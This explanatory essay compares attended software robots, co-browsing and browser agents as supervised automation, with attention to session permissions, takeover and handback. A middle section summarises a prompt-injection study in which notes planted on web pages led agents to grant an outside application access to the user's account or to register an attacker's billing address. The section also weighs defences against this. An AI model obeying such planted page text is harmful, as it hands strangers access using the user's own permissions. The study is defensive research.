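# Attended software robots and co-browsing as precedents for supervised browser agents

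## Software robots, co-browsing and browser agents: what they are

Robotic process automation (RPA) software carries out office tasks by following a fixed script of clicks and keystrokes in ordinary applications. Co-browsing shares a customer's live website session with a support worker, who can see and sometimes operate the page. Companies have sold both since the early 2000s, and both can leave a person watching while another person or software controls the mouse. Browser agents, which reached the public in 2025, use an AI model to read web pages and choose what to click and type to carry out a user's request. The user is responsible for noticing when the agent goes wrong.

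Software robots, co-browsing and browser agents can be compared on one small task, claiming back the cost of a hotel after a work trip. The employee signs in to the company's expenses website, opens a new claim, types the date and the amount, picks a category, attaches the bill and presses Submit. A manager later approves or rejects the claim. Expense reports are the stock example in the documentation of UiPath, one of the largest RPA vendors. They suit this comparison because the work is dull, it involves money, and the Submit button matters far more than the others.

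### Software robots

A software robot, or bot, is a single running robotic process automation (RPA) script. It operates the same windows and web pages that a person would, so nobody has to change the applications or build a data connection between them. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (Laakmann, Ciftci and Janiesch, 2025) describes the typical job as the "swivel-chair process", in which a worker takes structured data from one application, applies a rule to it and re-enters it in another.

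Developers usually build the script as a flowchart, and many start from a recording. Vu, Leopold and van der Aa (2025), in *What is Business Process Automation Anyway?*, reviewed the websites of 18 vendors and found that about 55 percent offered a recorder, which captures a person's every click and keystroke during a task and turns the sequence into a bot. A recording tends to capture only what Laakmann and colleagues call the "happy path", the run in which nothing unusual comes up, so a recording of one domestic hotel claim has no instructions for a bill in a foreign currency.

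The script also needs a way to find the Submit button. Screen position is the obvious method and a poor one, since windows move and pages reflow. UiPath's *About Selectors* describes the usual alternative: the software stores a description of the button and of the things that contain it, and calls this description a selector. For the expenses site it might look like this:

```
<html app='chrome.exe' title='New expense claim' />
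<webctrl tag='BUTTON' aaname='Submit' />
```

The first line identifies the browser window, and the last line identifies the button inside it. Longer selectors add the layers in between. When the script reaches this step, the software looks for a window that matches the first line, looks inside it for an element that matches the second, and clicks it. Microsoft's *UI automation actions* describes a similar scheme for Power Automate, a competing product.

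A selector is reliable only if the attributes it uses stay constant. If the page title contained the claim number, a selector that used the title from Monday's claim would match nothing on Tuesday, and the step would fail. Some web applications change their layout or internal labels in ways the development tool cannot predict, so a developer has to write the selector by hand. A selector also holds no information about what a button is for. If the web team relabels Submit as Send, the robot stops, but if the team keeps the label and makes the button also close the whole month's claims, the robot still presses it.

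RPA can run with or without a person present. In attended automation, an employee starts the robot and stays while it runs, usually on the employee's own computer. Microsoft defines attended automation as a script running in the session the user already has open. TechTarget's *Attended vs. unattended RPA bots* gives the example of a call-centre worker who picks up a call and starts a bot that gathers the customer's details from several applications. In the expense case, the employee supplies the login, and the robot fills in the form, attaches the bill and submits it.

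Unattended automation starts on a schedule or in response to an event, and runs under its own login with nobody present. A bot might send management reports at nine every morning, or archive an invoice once another system marks it paid. TechTarget gives the example of a bank that wants to raise cash-machine limits on every customer account before a hurricane. Approving small expense claims is also a job for unattended automation, because UiPath holds that an attended robot must never have permissions its user lacks. People handle only exceptions, which are cases the script cannot finish and sets aside.

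All 18 vendors in the market study sold both attended and unattended robots, but this is little evidence of demand because the ranking that supplied the sample had selected for vendors that sold both. Carl Lehmann, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that the vast majority of bots then being built ran unattended, and Laakmann and colleagues also report a shift away from the desktop. Attended robots, the kind that resembles a supervised browser agent, are therefore probably less common.

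### Co-browsing and remote support

In co-browsing, a change that one person makes to a web page also appears in another person's browser. According to *Instant Co-Browsing* (Esenther, 2002), such a system has to synchronize the page, the scroll position, a shared pointer, and the text in form fields, character by character as someone types. The participants would typically also be on the phone. For example, an employee who cannot tell which category a hotel bill belongs to might call the finance helpdesk, and the helper, looking at the same half-finished expense claim, could point to the right category or select it.

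Remote support is broader than co-browsing because it lets a helper see or control another person's whole screen or device. Esenther's example is Microsoft NetMeeting, a conferencing program that recreated a user's entire screen, or chosen windows, on other people's computers. Every participant had to install it and register for it beforehand. In a remote-support session, the helpdesk sees the expense claim and any email or payslip the employee has left open next to it, which co-browsing would not show.

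### Browser agents

A browser agent works without a script for the task. A program around the model sends it the user's request and the current state of the page, as text, a screenshot or both. The model returns an action, such as clicking a button or typing into a field. The program carries out the action in the browser and sends back the updated page, which the model checks for changes before choosing the next action. The loop runs until the model returns a question for the user or a report that the task is done, or until the user stops it. According to the documentation for OpenAI's Chrome extension, the loop can include text the agent reads from a page, screenshots, and tool calls, which are structured requests from the model for the surrounding program to do something.

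Given the hotel bill and the instruction to claim it back, an agent reads the form, matches the fields to the bill and fills them in. If the site has added a mandatory "cost centre" box since last month, the agent can look for the answer elsewhere, ask, or guess. After pressing Submit, it reads the new page for a confirmation or an error message. The same model normally chooses the action and checks the result, which weakens the check. If it mistook a total in euros for one in pounds when filling in the form, it may well make the same mistake when reading the confirmation.

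### A short history

RPA builds on older techniques. TechTarget's *The evolution of RPA, from macros to process transformation* traces the idea to macros, stored sequences of commands that a computer replays, which date from the 1950s. In the early 1980s, banks wrote programs to capture figures from financial data services such as Reuters and Quotron. Reading data off a display this way became known as screen scraping. Early tools that recorded a user's actions replayed exact mouse movements, as Laakmann and colleagues recount, so they could fail if a window had moved. RPA addressed this by identifying elements on the screen by their descriptions instead of their coordinates.

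Three companies built businesses on software robots. Blue Prism began in 2001 by automating repetitive work in banks. Automation Anywhere followed in 2003, under the name Tethys Solutions and with the slogan "a bot on every desktop", and UiPath started in a small apartment in Bucharest in 2005. None of them called the product robotic process automation (RPA) at the time. The analyst Phil Fersht wrote of "robotic automation" in 2012, and Pat Geary of Blue Prism added the word "process" later that year. Most of this history comes from recollections that the companies' own executives gave TechTarget, including Geary's claim that he coined the term. The dates are probably right, but the claims about who made which breakthrough are less reliable.

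Shared control of one window originated separately, in academic research. In the late 1980s Saul Greenberg's research group in Calgary built a system that showed one text-based application on the screens of everyone in a remote meeting. GroupLab's *Share*, the group's page on the project, explains that the designers separated window sharing from "floor control", the rule for who may type, so they could try several rules on the same system. In one version anyone could take the keyboard from anyone else, and in another the participants took turns in order. In others a mediator assigned the keyboard, or the software passed it on when it detected a pause.

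By 2002, companies were selling co-browsing tools to customer support centres. Esenther names two products, Hipbone and one from WebDialogs, and notes that tools of this type ran each session through a program on the service representative's computer. Esenther also complains that many existing systems made users take turns, which drew their attention from the page to the control for requesting a turn. Later that decade, IBM researchers brought macro recording to the web browser with CoScripter. From 2025, browser agents could act without a recording.

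### Browser agents at the end of 2026

The products change quickly. In July, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, after about ten months. OpenAI has since moved the agent into the browser people already use. On 15 October 2026 it gave its ChatGPT extension for Chrome the ability to work in a user's open tabs. According to *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026), the extension only reads the tabs in Chat mode, but in Work mode it can send messages, fill in forms and download files, typically on sites where the user is already signed in. In one of OpenAI's sample prompts, the user asks the agent to fill in a registration form "and stop before submitting". The extension is available on every ChatGPT plan, although Rijo could not establish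 whether tab control is too.

Chrome is one of several places where ChatGPT can act. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* also describes control of desktop applications and a separate browser inside the ChatGPT app. ChatGPT can also use a browser that runs in the cloud. By default, it asks before using any website there, and consequential actions need separate confirmation, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. The reviewer had mixed results. Some sites blocked the login, and the agent sometimes asked the user to take over when a frozen interface made that impossible. This was one person's trial, but it suggests that users may not always be able to take over, even when a product lists that feature.

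Anthropic's rival product, Claude in Chrome, works from a browser side panel and has a looser default setting. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* explains that, by default, Claude works continuously, reviews each action for safety and pauses when something needs the user's approval. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes a stricter mode with more prompts and another mode that skips all approvals and has no automatic checks on actions. On some websites, Claude needs approval for every action. Google has built its Gemini assistant into Chrome.

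### Who acts and who watches

| Practice | Who or what chooses the next action | Who should be watching |
|---|---|---|
| Attended robot | A script, written in advance | The employee who started it |
| Unattended robot | A script, written in advance | Nobody during the run; staff deal with exceptions |
| Co-browsing | A human helper, or the customer | The customer, while the helper acts |
| Remote support | A human helper, or the device's user | The device's user, while the helper acts |
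| Browser agent | An AI model, step by step | The user, more or less closely depending on the settings |

Rather like an attended robot, an agent in a side panel runs on the employee's computer and uses the employee's logins, with the employee nearby. Much of what companies worked out for robots ought to apply to agents too, starting with whose permissions count. But a developer chose the robot's steps in advance and could test them, and an employee who has watched it file forty hotel claims knows what the next one should look like. An agent may take a different route through the same form each time. Its supervisor has to judge whether a step makes sense, which is harder than noticing that a step is out of place.

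Unlike an attended robot, a human helper in co-browsing chooses each click on the spot, as a browser agent does. That is a reason to hide parts of the page from the helper and disable certain buttons, and both measures could apply to a model. But the helper is a person with an employer, and the customer can ask over the phone why the helper clicked something. A co-browsing customer watches someone who knows the website better, whereas the employee beside an attended robot generally knows the job and could do it by hand. Someone who gives an agent an expense claim could be in either position.

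An agent takes in the text of a page along with its instructions, so a sentence that somebody planted in the page can change what the agent does next. This problem has no real counterpart in RPA, where a script that copies a comment field copies it as data, whatever it contains.

The distinction between scripts and models is also becoming less clear. Microsoft's *Self-healing (preview)* describes a Power Automate feature for when a script cannot find a button. If ordinary retries fail, the software takes a stored image of the missing element, the title of its window and a picture of the full desktop, and uses two language models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to identify the most likely match so that the script can continue. A developer has to switch the feature on for each action, and it covers only actions on a single element. With self-healing on, the robot that used to stop when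 Submit became Send can find and press the renamed button. Microsoft warns that the feature may occasionally pick an unintended element, and an employee watching this happen would have good reason to think the robot was still following its script.

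## Whose session and whose permissions the robot uses

When someone signs in to Windows, the system opens a session, which consists of a desktop, the programs running on it, and the mouse and keyboard input that reaches them. Programs in the session normally get the permissions of the account used to sign in. A company that installs a software robot has to pick a session for it, and that choice affects who can see or disturb the robot and what the robot is allowed to do.

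### Where the robots run

An attended robot usually runs on the employee's own desktop and, according to Microsoft's *Attended and unattended scenarios*, needs no Windows login of its own. The robot that files the hotel claim opens a browser on the employee's screen, and the employee can watch it fill in each field. The robot and the employee share one mouse, one keyboard and one active window. If the script enters the amount by sending keystrokes and the employee clicks on a new email at that moment, the amount may end up in the email. Some scripts avoid this by setting the field's value through the application instead. If a script needs the real mouse, the employee has to leave the computer alone until the script finishes.

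UiPath and Microsoft both let the attended robot run in a window beside the employee's work. Microsoft calls this picture-in-picture, and UiPath now calls it a robot session. The window can hold either a child session or a virtual desktop. A child session is a second Windows session on the same computer under the same employee's account, while a virtual desktop is an extra desktop inside the existing session. Microsoft's *Run desktop flows in picture-in-picture* recommends the child session for scripts that need physical mouse clicks. Physical clicks, screenshots and image matching do not work in a Power Automate virtual desktop, so the script has to rely on selectors.

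The separation is only partial. A child session in Power Automate shares its clipboard with the main session, so if an employee copies a phone number at the wrong moment, the robot could paste it into the amount field of the claim. Office applications cannot be open in both sessions at once, and a browser cannot use the same profile in both. Power Automate therefore gives the robot's browser a fresh profile by default, so the robot will probably have to log in to the expenses site again.

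Employees can also still type and click in the robot's picture-in-picture window. In *Stop User From Interacting with UiPath Robots*, a reposted question and answer, a developer complains that this breaks the robot. The suggested fix is a script step called Block User Input. Microsoft has a "View only" setting for the same purpose. Errors are easier to miss in this window than on the main desktop, since the employee is busy with something else and may have minimised it. If the employee closes the window, a script on Microsoft's virtual desktop carries on, but a robot in UiPath's child session stops.

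Unattended robots usually run on a separate machine. Power Automate opens a remote desktop connection to the machine, signs in with stored credentials, runs the script, signs out and reports what happened. Microsoft states that the screen stays locked throughout so that no one can see the script running. On Windows 10 and 11, any other open session, even a locked one, blocks the run. On a forum, Power Automate user JamesRobson described closing a remote desktop window on a server without signing out. The attended test then failed because the server had no unlocked session, and the unattended test failed because the disconnected session was still open. Signing out fixed the unattended run.

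Those failures produce an error message, but a difference in screen resolution may not. Buttons move when a remote session has a different resolution from the one the developer used. A script that can't find a button stops, but one that uses mouse or keyboard actions can operate the wrong element, Microsoft warns, and nobody will see the mistake if the screen is locked.

### The permission ceiling

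UiPath gives an example to explain its rule that an attended robot must never have permissions its user lacks. In the example, a developer extends the expense robot so that, after filing the claim, it logs in to the approval system with an approver's password and approves any claim under 200 euros. The script applies the limit correctly.

The employee starts the robot, waits until it has logged in to the approval system, and pauses it. An approver's session is now open on the employee's desktop. The employee can approve the hotel claim for any amount, and other people's claims too, because the 200-euro limit was in the script, which is no longer running. The employee can do this without technical skill or a fault in the software.

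UiPath explains that there is no way to ensure security isolation between a running automation and the person at the machine. Pausing the robot is only one way for an employee to gain its access. UiPath's *Robot session (previously Picture-in-Picture)* describes a Join button that expands the robot's window to full screen so that the employee can work in it, and any such feature gives the employee whatever logins the robot has open. Blocking the employee's input reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, since a script that crashes after logging in could leave the approval system open on an unlocked desktop. A company could remove the pause and stop buttons, but then the employee could not stop a robot that was going wrong, which is much of the reason for having an employee there.

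The rule therefore limits the robot but does not restrict the takeover features. It also requires the employee to know and type in any password the robot needs. If the company follows both parts, taking over the robot gives the employee no extra access, because the employee could already open by hand every screen the robot can open.

Security researchers know the underlying problem as the confused deputy. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, recounts the original case, a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file and let its caller choose the name of the output file. A caller who typed the billing file's name could have it overwritten, although only the compiler had the right to do that. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) writes the condition using a set R of permitted pairs, each pairing a person or program with a resource. A confused-deputy attack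 occurs when the agent accesses a target for a user and

$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R.$$

In the paper's example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access to list everyone's salary. This is easier than in UiPath's case, where the employee had to pause the robot at the right moment. The permission ceiling rules out both cases because the robot or agent may access only what the user may access.

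### Stored credentials and separation of duties

An unattended robot can still approve small claims. In UiPath, an administrator stores the approver's login as a credential asset, and the developer's script refers to the asset without containing the password. The system logs who obtains and manages the credentials. Companies can also keep robot passwords in an outside vault, such as CyberArk or Azure Key Vault. According to UiPath's *Unattended automation*, only people with an administrator role can create robot accounts. The robot works behind a locked screen, which hides its mistakes but also keeps employees away from its login.

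This arrangement supports separation of duties, the accounting principle that no one person should control every step of a payment. The employee files the claim, the robot approves it under a rule, a developer writes the rule, and an administrator manages the password. UiPath says unattended work needs "elevated permissions", while Microsoft says its unattended scripts cannot run with elevated privileges. These statements probably don't conflict, because Microsoft appears to mean administrator rights on the Windows machine, while the right to approve a claim comes from the expenses system.

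A vault protects the password but doesn't restrict what the robot does after logging in. A developer who raised the limit in the script from 200 euros to 20,000 and then filed a claim would defeat the separation without learning the password. The company therefore needs a second person to review changes to the script. Employees can influence the robot too, for instance by splitting a 300-euro bill into two claims below the limit.

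### Agents in the user's own browser and elsewhere

ChatGPT's Chrome extension and Claude in Chrome use the logins already active in the user's browser. Each website applies the signed-in user's permissions, so the agent's access is almost automatically limited to the user's, and the user gains no access by taking over. OpenAI's discontinued Atlas browser also had a more restricted logged-out mode, in which, OpenAI explained, the agent used none of the existing cookies, the small files by which websites recognise a signed-in browser. On certain sensitive sites, such as a bank's, the Atlas agent paused to make sure the user was watching.

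OpenAI's cloud browser runs the agent on a remote machine. OpenAI's documentation used to rule out signing in to websites there, but Notebookcheck reported in August 2026 that the agent now stops at a login page and shows a form for the username, password and any two-factor code. The details go straight to the remote browser. According to MacStories, the model has no access to them, and the browser stores cookies so the user can return to a signed-in session later.

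That protects the password and keeps the agent away from the user's other tabs. But the cookies still give the agent the same access to the site as the user, even when it runs on a separate machine. OpenAI advises users of its ChatGPT agent to avoid sensitive logins or log out when done, and to clear the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions.

By default, agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio can give users more access than their own permissions allow. The product's computer-use tool operates Windows with a virtual mouse and keyboard. It can run in a browser that Microsoft hosts, on a pool of cloud PCs, or on one of the customer's own computers. *Configure where computer use runs*, a Microsoft guide, recommends dedicating that computer to the agent to avoid interruptions. The default setting, called maker-provided credentials, uses the login of the person who built the agent.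 Microsoft warns that if the maker shares such an agent, anyone using it can act with the maker's access on that machine. If a finance manager built an expenses agent this way and shared it with the team, any member could ask it to approve a claim.

Microsoft recommends this default for autonomous agents, where it makes sense because an agent that runs overnight with nobody giving it instructions is much like an unattended robot and has to be given a login. The danger comes when other people can use that login through a chat window. The other setting, end-user credentials, requires each person to have their own access to the machine, which limits the agent there to what that person could do. But the tool can also store passwords for particular websites, and if those belong to the maker, users may again be able to act with the maker's access on those sites.

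Since August 2026, administrators have had a stronger control, a setting that blocks maker-provided credentials across all of an agent's tools. A Microsoft notice that itelio reproduced gave 25 August as the general release date. The setting is off by default, so the exception remains unless an administrator enables the setting.

Windows has adopted a rule very close to UiPath's. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview called the agent workspace, in which each agent gets its own account and session on the user's computer. An agent's permissions must not exceed those of the user who starts it, and Windows Latest (2025) reports that Microsoft enforces this with access control lists, the records attached to files that name who may open them. Agents can request access to six personal folders, including Documents and Downloads. In newer preview builds, the user can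 always allow this, decide each time, or never allow it.

A separate account can also have far fewer permissions than the user has. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) promises that agents can work "without being granted the full authority of the user's session". The main tool is Microsoft Execution Containers, which restrict the files and network addresses an agent can reach. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported their general release in October and said that an agent cannot change its own policy. Separate identities are less developed. When the containers were released, *Microsoft Execution Containers* said only that Windows would "soon" help distinguish an agent's activity from its user's. In November, Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a preview that lets agents on cloud PCs open a company's internal applications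 under agent identities.

An identity of that kind could be very useful for the expense claim, because the company could give the agent an account that can only draft claims. A public website that accepts only the customer's own login doesn't offer this option. Running the browser in a container cannot create it either, because a rule that lets the agent reach the site does not by itself distinguish the Submit button from the Approve button.

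### When a web page misleads the agent

The permission ceiling protects the company from the user. It protects the user much less if the agent reads a misleading page, because the agent can do a lot of damage with the user's legitimate permissions.

Hossen tested this with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, running in an open-source browser framework. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about a billing export. A note planted on the page said the export was blocked until somebody cleared an access review, and told the reader to use the "default positive option". The link led to a consent screen where an outside application requested access to the user's account. In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks, and the page supplied an outside address for the account's billing events. With no defence in place, the agent approved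 the access or registered the address in all 73 attack runs. It did neither in the 92 runs where the note was harmless.

The agent did not break UiPath's rule in any of those runs. The formula above does not describe the attack, because its first condition requires a user who lacks access, and the account holder was entitled to approve the application and register the address. A check of the user's permissions would have allowed all 73 actions, even though nothing in the agent's task gave it a reason to take them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example of the same gap, in which a user authorizes an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox and text in one message leads it to start a payment. The payment tool receives a valid credential and cannot detect that the instruction came from the email.

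The attacker succeeded every time partly because of the test conditions. Hossen's server required no confirmation outside the page, whereas OpenAI designed its cloud browser to ask the user before consequential actions. The planted notes were also direct and easy to see. On another version of the pages, an older OpenAI model, gpt-5.4, approved the access in 4 of 10 runs, and in none of 10 when the note was less direct and in small print. The runs date from June 2026, and later models may resist better. But the result shows that an agent can give a stranger access to the account while staying entirely within its user's permissions.

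Browsers normally stop a script on one website from reading another site's pages, a protection called the same-origin policy. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, found that existing agentic browsers frequently break this separation, in ordinary use as well as under attack. For example, an agent can copy data from a payslip in one tab into a form in another when the user has permission to open both.

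Attended robots rarely had this problem because their scripts set a second, much tighter limit on what they could do. A manager's login might allow both filing and approving expense claims, but the robot that files the manager's hotel claim has no approval step in its script, and text on a page can't add one. Replacing the script with a model removes that limit, so the agent can use all of the manager's permissions. Allow lists restore part of the limit by naming the sites where an agent may act. But Microsoft notes that in Copilot Studio the list does not stop the model from opening other sites, so the model might still read text on an unlisted page.

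Hossen tried two ways of making approvals depend on the user's task. One was to instruct Claude Haiku 4.5 that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorize an approval. The access grant still went through in 7 of 10 attacks. It went through in only 1 of 10 on pages whose addresses and markup labelled the attacker's material as untrusted, so a test on only those pages would have made the instruction seem much more effective than it was.

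The other defence was a check at the service that receives the approval. Before the agent starts, the service gets a list of the exact application and account, or web address, named in the user's task. For a request to summarize a page, the list is empty. The agent was misled as easily as before and sent the unauthorized request in all 70 attack runs, but the service rejected every one. The action went through in all 73 runs where the task named it.

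When the task named one account and the page requested another, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong one in all 5 runs. The service stopped these submissions only because the list included the account. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch in all 8 of its runs and sent nothing.

This is good evidence that the check works when the list is correct, but weak evidence that anyone can produce such lists for ordinary requests, because Hossen's program recognised only the task wordings used in the experiment. The service also has to know that an agent is driving the session and receive the list through a channel that web pages cannot alter. A company running agents on its own expenses system could arrange this, but an individual using a browser extension would depend on the website's owner to do it.

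The check also left attackers a way to get approval through the user. In 49 of the 53 blocked attacks on the consent screen, the agent listed approving the access review as a next step for the user in its final answer. The user has the permission the attacker needs, and the check would not block an approval made by hand because the request would not come from the agent.

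## How control passes between person and machine

An attended robot and the employee whose computer it runs on can both move the mouse, as can a helper and a customer sharing a web page. Both pairs need a rule for who has control, like the floor control in GroupLab's Share system, where "the floor" meant permission to type into the shared window.

Share needed such a rule because it let several people use ordinary single-user programs together, such as the text editor Emacs. Such an editor treats every keystroke as one person's typing. If two people typed "hotel" and "train" at the same time without a rule, the screen might show "htortaeiln".

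### Floor control

Under Share's pre-emptive rule, anyone can take the floor at any moment. If Ack takes it while Saul is halfway through a word, Ack's typing goes into the document and the rest of Saul's word does not. This helps someone who wants to stop a mistake, but two people could keep taking the floor from each other and get nothing done. A round-robin rule prevents this. Only the person with the floor sees a button marked Next Person's Turn, which passes the floor to the next person in a fixed order. Typing out of turn has no effect, even when someone has a good reason to interrupt.

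Share also had a version in which the holder kept the floor until releasing it. A holder who left without releasing it would block everyone else. Pause detection avoids this by freeing the floor when typing stops, but software can't easily tell whether someone has finished or is thinking. With a central mediator, one person decides who types next, so two people who want the floor at once must wait for the mediator.

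An attended robot on the employee's own desktop works without floor control, so an amount meant for the expense claim can end up in an email. A script step that blocks the employee's input gives the robot the floor. A browser agent with a takeover button uses one-sided pre-emption, in which the user can take the floor from the agent, but the agent normally has to wait for the user to return it.

The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a database of agent products, describes an agent that could ask the user for feedback and, in some cases, continue if the user didn't reply. OpenAI has since withdrawn that product. Continuing without a reply has the same weakness as pause detection, since a silent user may agree with the agent or may be away from the screen.

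### CoScripter and the word "you"

IBM's CoScripter made turn-taking part of the script. Leshed, Haber and colleagues, in *CoScripter* (2008), began by interviewing 18 employees of a large company about their office routines, and 14 of them described dealing with the online expense system. The researchers then built a plug-in for the Firefox browser that recorded what a person did on a website and stored it as plain English, such as "click the Search button". Employees could edit a script like any other text and share it on a wiki, a website that its readers can change. A script for the hotel claim might look like this:

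```
go to the expenses site
click the "New claim" button
you enter the amount
select "Hotel" from the "Category" list
you click the "Submit" button
```

CoScripter carries out the instructions until it reaches one that contains the word "you", then waits for the person to do that step. In this script, the employee types the amount and presses Submit. If somebody deletes "you" from the last line, the software presses Submit instead. An employee who has never written a program can read the script beforehand and see who will do each step, which a list of selectors would not show.

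CoScripter could fill in some missing values, such as a phone number, without pausing for the person. It took them from a small personal database that it kept for each user and first filled from the company's staff directory. The "you" steps could then cover things that the software didn't know or that the person preferred to do.

In "run" mode, CoScripter played the whole script without stopping, apart from those pauses. In step-by-step mode it carried out one instruction at a time, which Leshed and colleagues considered useful for learning an unfamiliar task. One employee stepped through a reporting script at least 28 times over five months, then stopped using it because he had memorised the steps.

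Most people who tried CoScripter did not keep using it. The company made it available in November 2006, and about 1,200 employees registered. Of the 601 who tried it, 54 were active users, meaning they had run scripts at least five times, used the tool for a week or more, and used it in the past two months. Another 43 had once been active but had stopped, and the other 504 never became active.

The researchers emailed everyone in those last two groups to ask why. Thirty people replied, and 23 gave reasons that had to do with CoScripter. Ten cited reliability, and seven had too few tasks worth automating. Five wanted features such as loops and conditions, and two had privacy concerns. Three had trouble coordinating scripts in which they and the software took turns.

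Three complaints out of 23 are weak evidence of how common this trouble was. Only about 5 percent of the people who received the email answered it. Also, only people who had used a script with a "you" step could have had this trouble, and Leshed and colleagues don't report how many of the 23 had used one.

Reliability also affects control. Four of the eight regular users the researchers interviewed described CoScripter misinterpreting an instruction in a script. If a script contained "click the Health link" and the page had no such link, CoScripter would click another link at random. Another user's script paused when it could not find a text box. Pausing is better because it returns control to the person where the problem occurred. After a wrong click, the script keeps control until the person notices the mistake and steps in.

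Interviewees also asked for scripts to resume automatically after the person completed a "you" step. This suggests that after typing the amount, the employee had to return to CoScripter's sidebar and resume the script by hand. Doing so would be tiresome in a script with several such steps and easy to forget in the middle of other work.

One user, whom the paper calls JL1, avoided handovers altogether by setting up CoScripter, an attended tool, to run unattended himself. He used the Windows Task Scheduler, which starts programs at set times, to run a script in the background six times each weekday and three times a day at weekends. The script sent a message through an online paging tool, and after creating it he had no contact with CoScripter's interface. A script used this way can't contain a "you" step, because nobody is there to carry it out, and nobody would see if it clicked the wrong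 link at night.

### How software knows that the person has finished

To restart automatically, the software must detect that the person's turn is over. Claxton and Blackwell, in *Mixed-Initiative Collaborative Workflow Support for Online Tasks* (2025), ran into this problem with a Chrome extension that builds on CoScripter's ideas. They designed it for people who struggle with online services, particularly older people with mild cognitive impairment. A volunteer encodes the steps of a task in advance. The extension can then display written instructions, outline the next button in pink, or carry out the steps itself until the user has to make a decision.

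The extension tracks the user's progress by detecting clicks, scrolling and typing. People often reach the right page by a route the volunteer did not foresee, so each instruction also has a Done button.

Six people who lacked confidence online tried the extension. One pressed Done without having performed the step. Another reached the next page by a route the extension did not detect, and pressed Done only after the researchers prompted them. Six people are too few to show how common either failure is, but both could happen in ordinary use. An employee who pressed Done too early in the expense claim could cause a script to move on to Submit with the amount still blank.

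Claxton and Blackwell propose hiding the button until the extension detects a new action. This would prevent an absent-minded press, but the button would still appear after an irrelevant click. Checking the result, for example whether the amount field contains a number, would be more reliable, although it would catch only a blank field and miss a wrong number.

The software can also take a turn too soon. Another participant complained that the page had "gone ballistic" because the extension scrolled it while the participant was still reading. Reading produces no clicks or keystrokes, so the extension had little evidence that the page was in use. A browser agent has just as little evidence that the person watching it is reading, though reading the form before the agent moves on may be that person's most useful work.

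### Takeover and handback in browser agents

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, in which the user pauses or stops an agent, from takeover, in which the user operates the page directly. In a handback, the user returns control to the agent after a takeover. A person can interrupt an agent just to think, but a takeover changes the page the agent will have to work with afterwards.

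Either the person or the agent can start a change of control. When OpenAI launched Operator, an early browser agent, in January 2025, it said in *Introducing Operator* that the agent would hand control back to the user when it got stuck. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT now also asks the user to take over, on a phone or computer, if it gets stuck while using its cloud browser. Users can also request control in the chat and receive a link. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes how Manus, a rival agent, shows a live view of its remote computer with a "Take Over" button. Manus users can also send further instructions while the agent works, which may correct it without a change of control.

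Agents ask for help only with problems they detect. If an agent filling in a claim misreads a total in euros as pounds, it will continue unless the user is watching and takes over. Cloud browser tasks continue after the user closes the computer, so the user may not see the mistake until the claim is finished.

A person can also take over too late to stop an action. Suppose the employee notices the wrong currency and takes over half a second after the agent has clicked Submit. The employee now controls the browser, but the claim is already on its way to the company's server. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* lists as open design problems whether an agent should abandon the current step at once or finish it, and how to reverse what it has just done. Stopping at once is harmless if the agent is halfway through typing in a field, but it could leave the user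 with no booking if the agent has cancelled one and not yet made its replacement.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies ways agents fail their users, argues that an interface cannot add an undo button afterwards unless the operation itself keeps what is needed to reverse it. An expenses site that lets employees withdraw a claim allows them to correct a mistaken submission, whichever agent they use. Without that function, the employee has to take over before the agent submits the claim.

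The same work finds that people who regained control of an agent generally did so from outside the interface they had used to direct it, for example through a second device or an administrator. Something had already gone wrong in these cases, so they don't show how often takeover fails in ordinary use. But they are evidence against designs in which the agent's own chat is the only way to take over.

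The agent may see very little while the user controls the browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for the withdrawn product, states that the system captured no screenshots during these takeovers. This kept passwords out of the record and away from the model, but the agent also missed everything else the user did. Durner, who tested the product and wrote about it on a personal blog, noted that the model had to work out the current state of the browser when it regained control.

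The agent can often resume from the current page alone. If the user took over to sign in, a page with the user's name at the top shows that the sign-in worked. But a page can show a change without showing the reason for it. Suppose an employee takes over and changes the date on a form from the date of the hotel bill to the date of arrival, because the finance department requires it. When the agent gets control back, it compares the form with the bill, finds a mismatch and changes the date back. A script would leave the date alone, because it has no step for checking the bill. It would continue with its next instruction, and might fail if the employee had left a different page open.

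*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* reports that Operator dealt with this by asking users, after a takeover, to record their changes before it resumed. A note such as "changed the date, finance wants the arrival date" would prevent the mistake above. However, the user has to remember and describe every change that matters, and may have taken over because doing the step was quicker than explaining it. Taking screenshots during the takeover would save the user this work, but the system might then capture the password.

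Returning control to the agent can also fail. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT agent would try to continue from where it had stopped, but might have to restart the run or ask the user to take over again. The user may therefore be unable to hand the task back even after completing the step correctly.

In the built-in browser of the ChatGPT desktop app, the user and ChatGPT can see the same page, and ChatGPT can wait while the user signs in. This is close to how Share works, with participants sharing one view and passing control between them. Users should spot an unwanted change more easily than in a remote browser that they open only when asked, if they keep watching the page.

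### Why passwords lead to so many handovers

In 2008, Leshed and colleagues gave entering a password as their example of a "you" step. UiPath's permission ceiling also leaves the password to the employee beside an attended robot. In both systems the person knows the password, so the software doesn't need to store it. The person often also has the phone that receives the security code, and in those cases the software couldn't complete the login even with the password.

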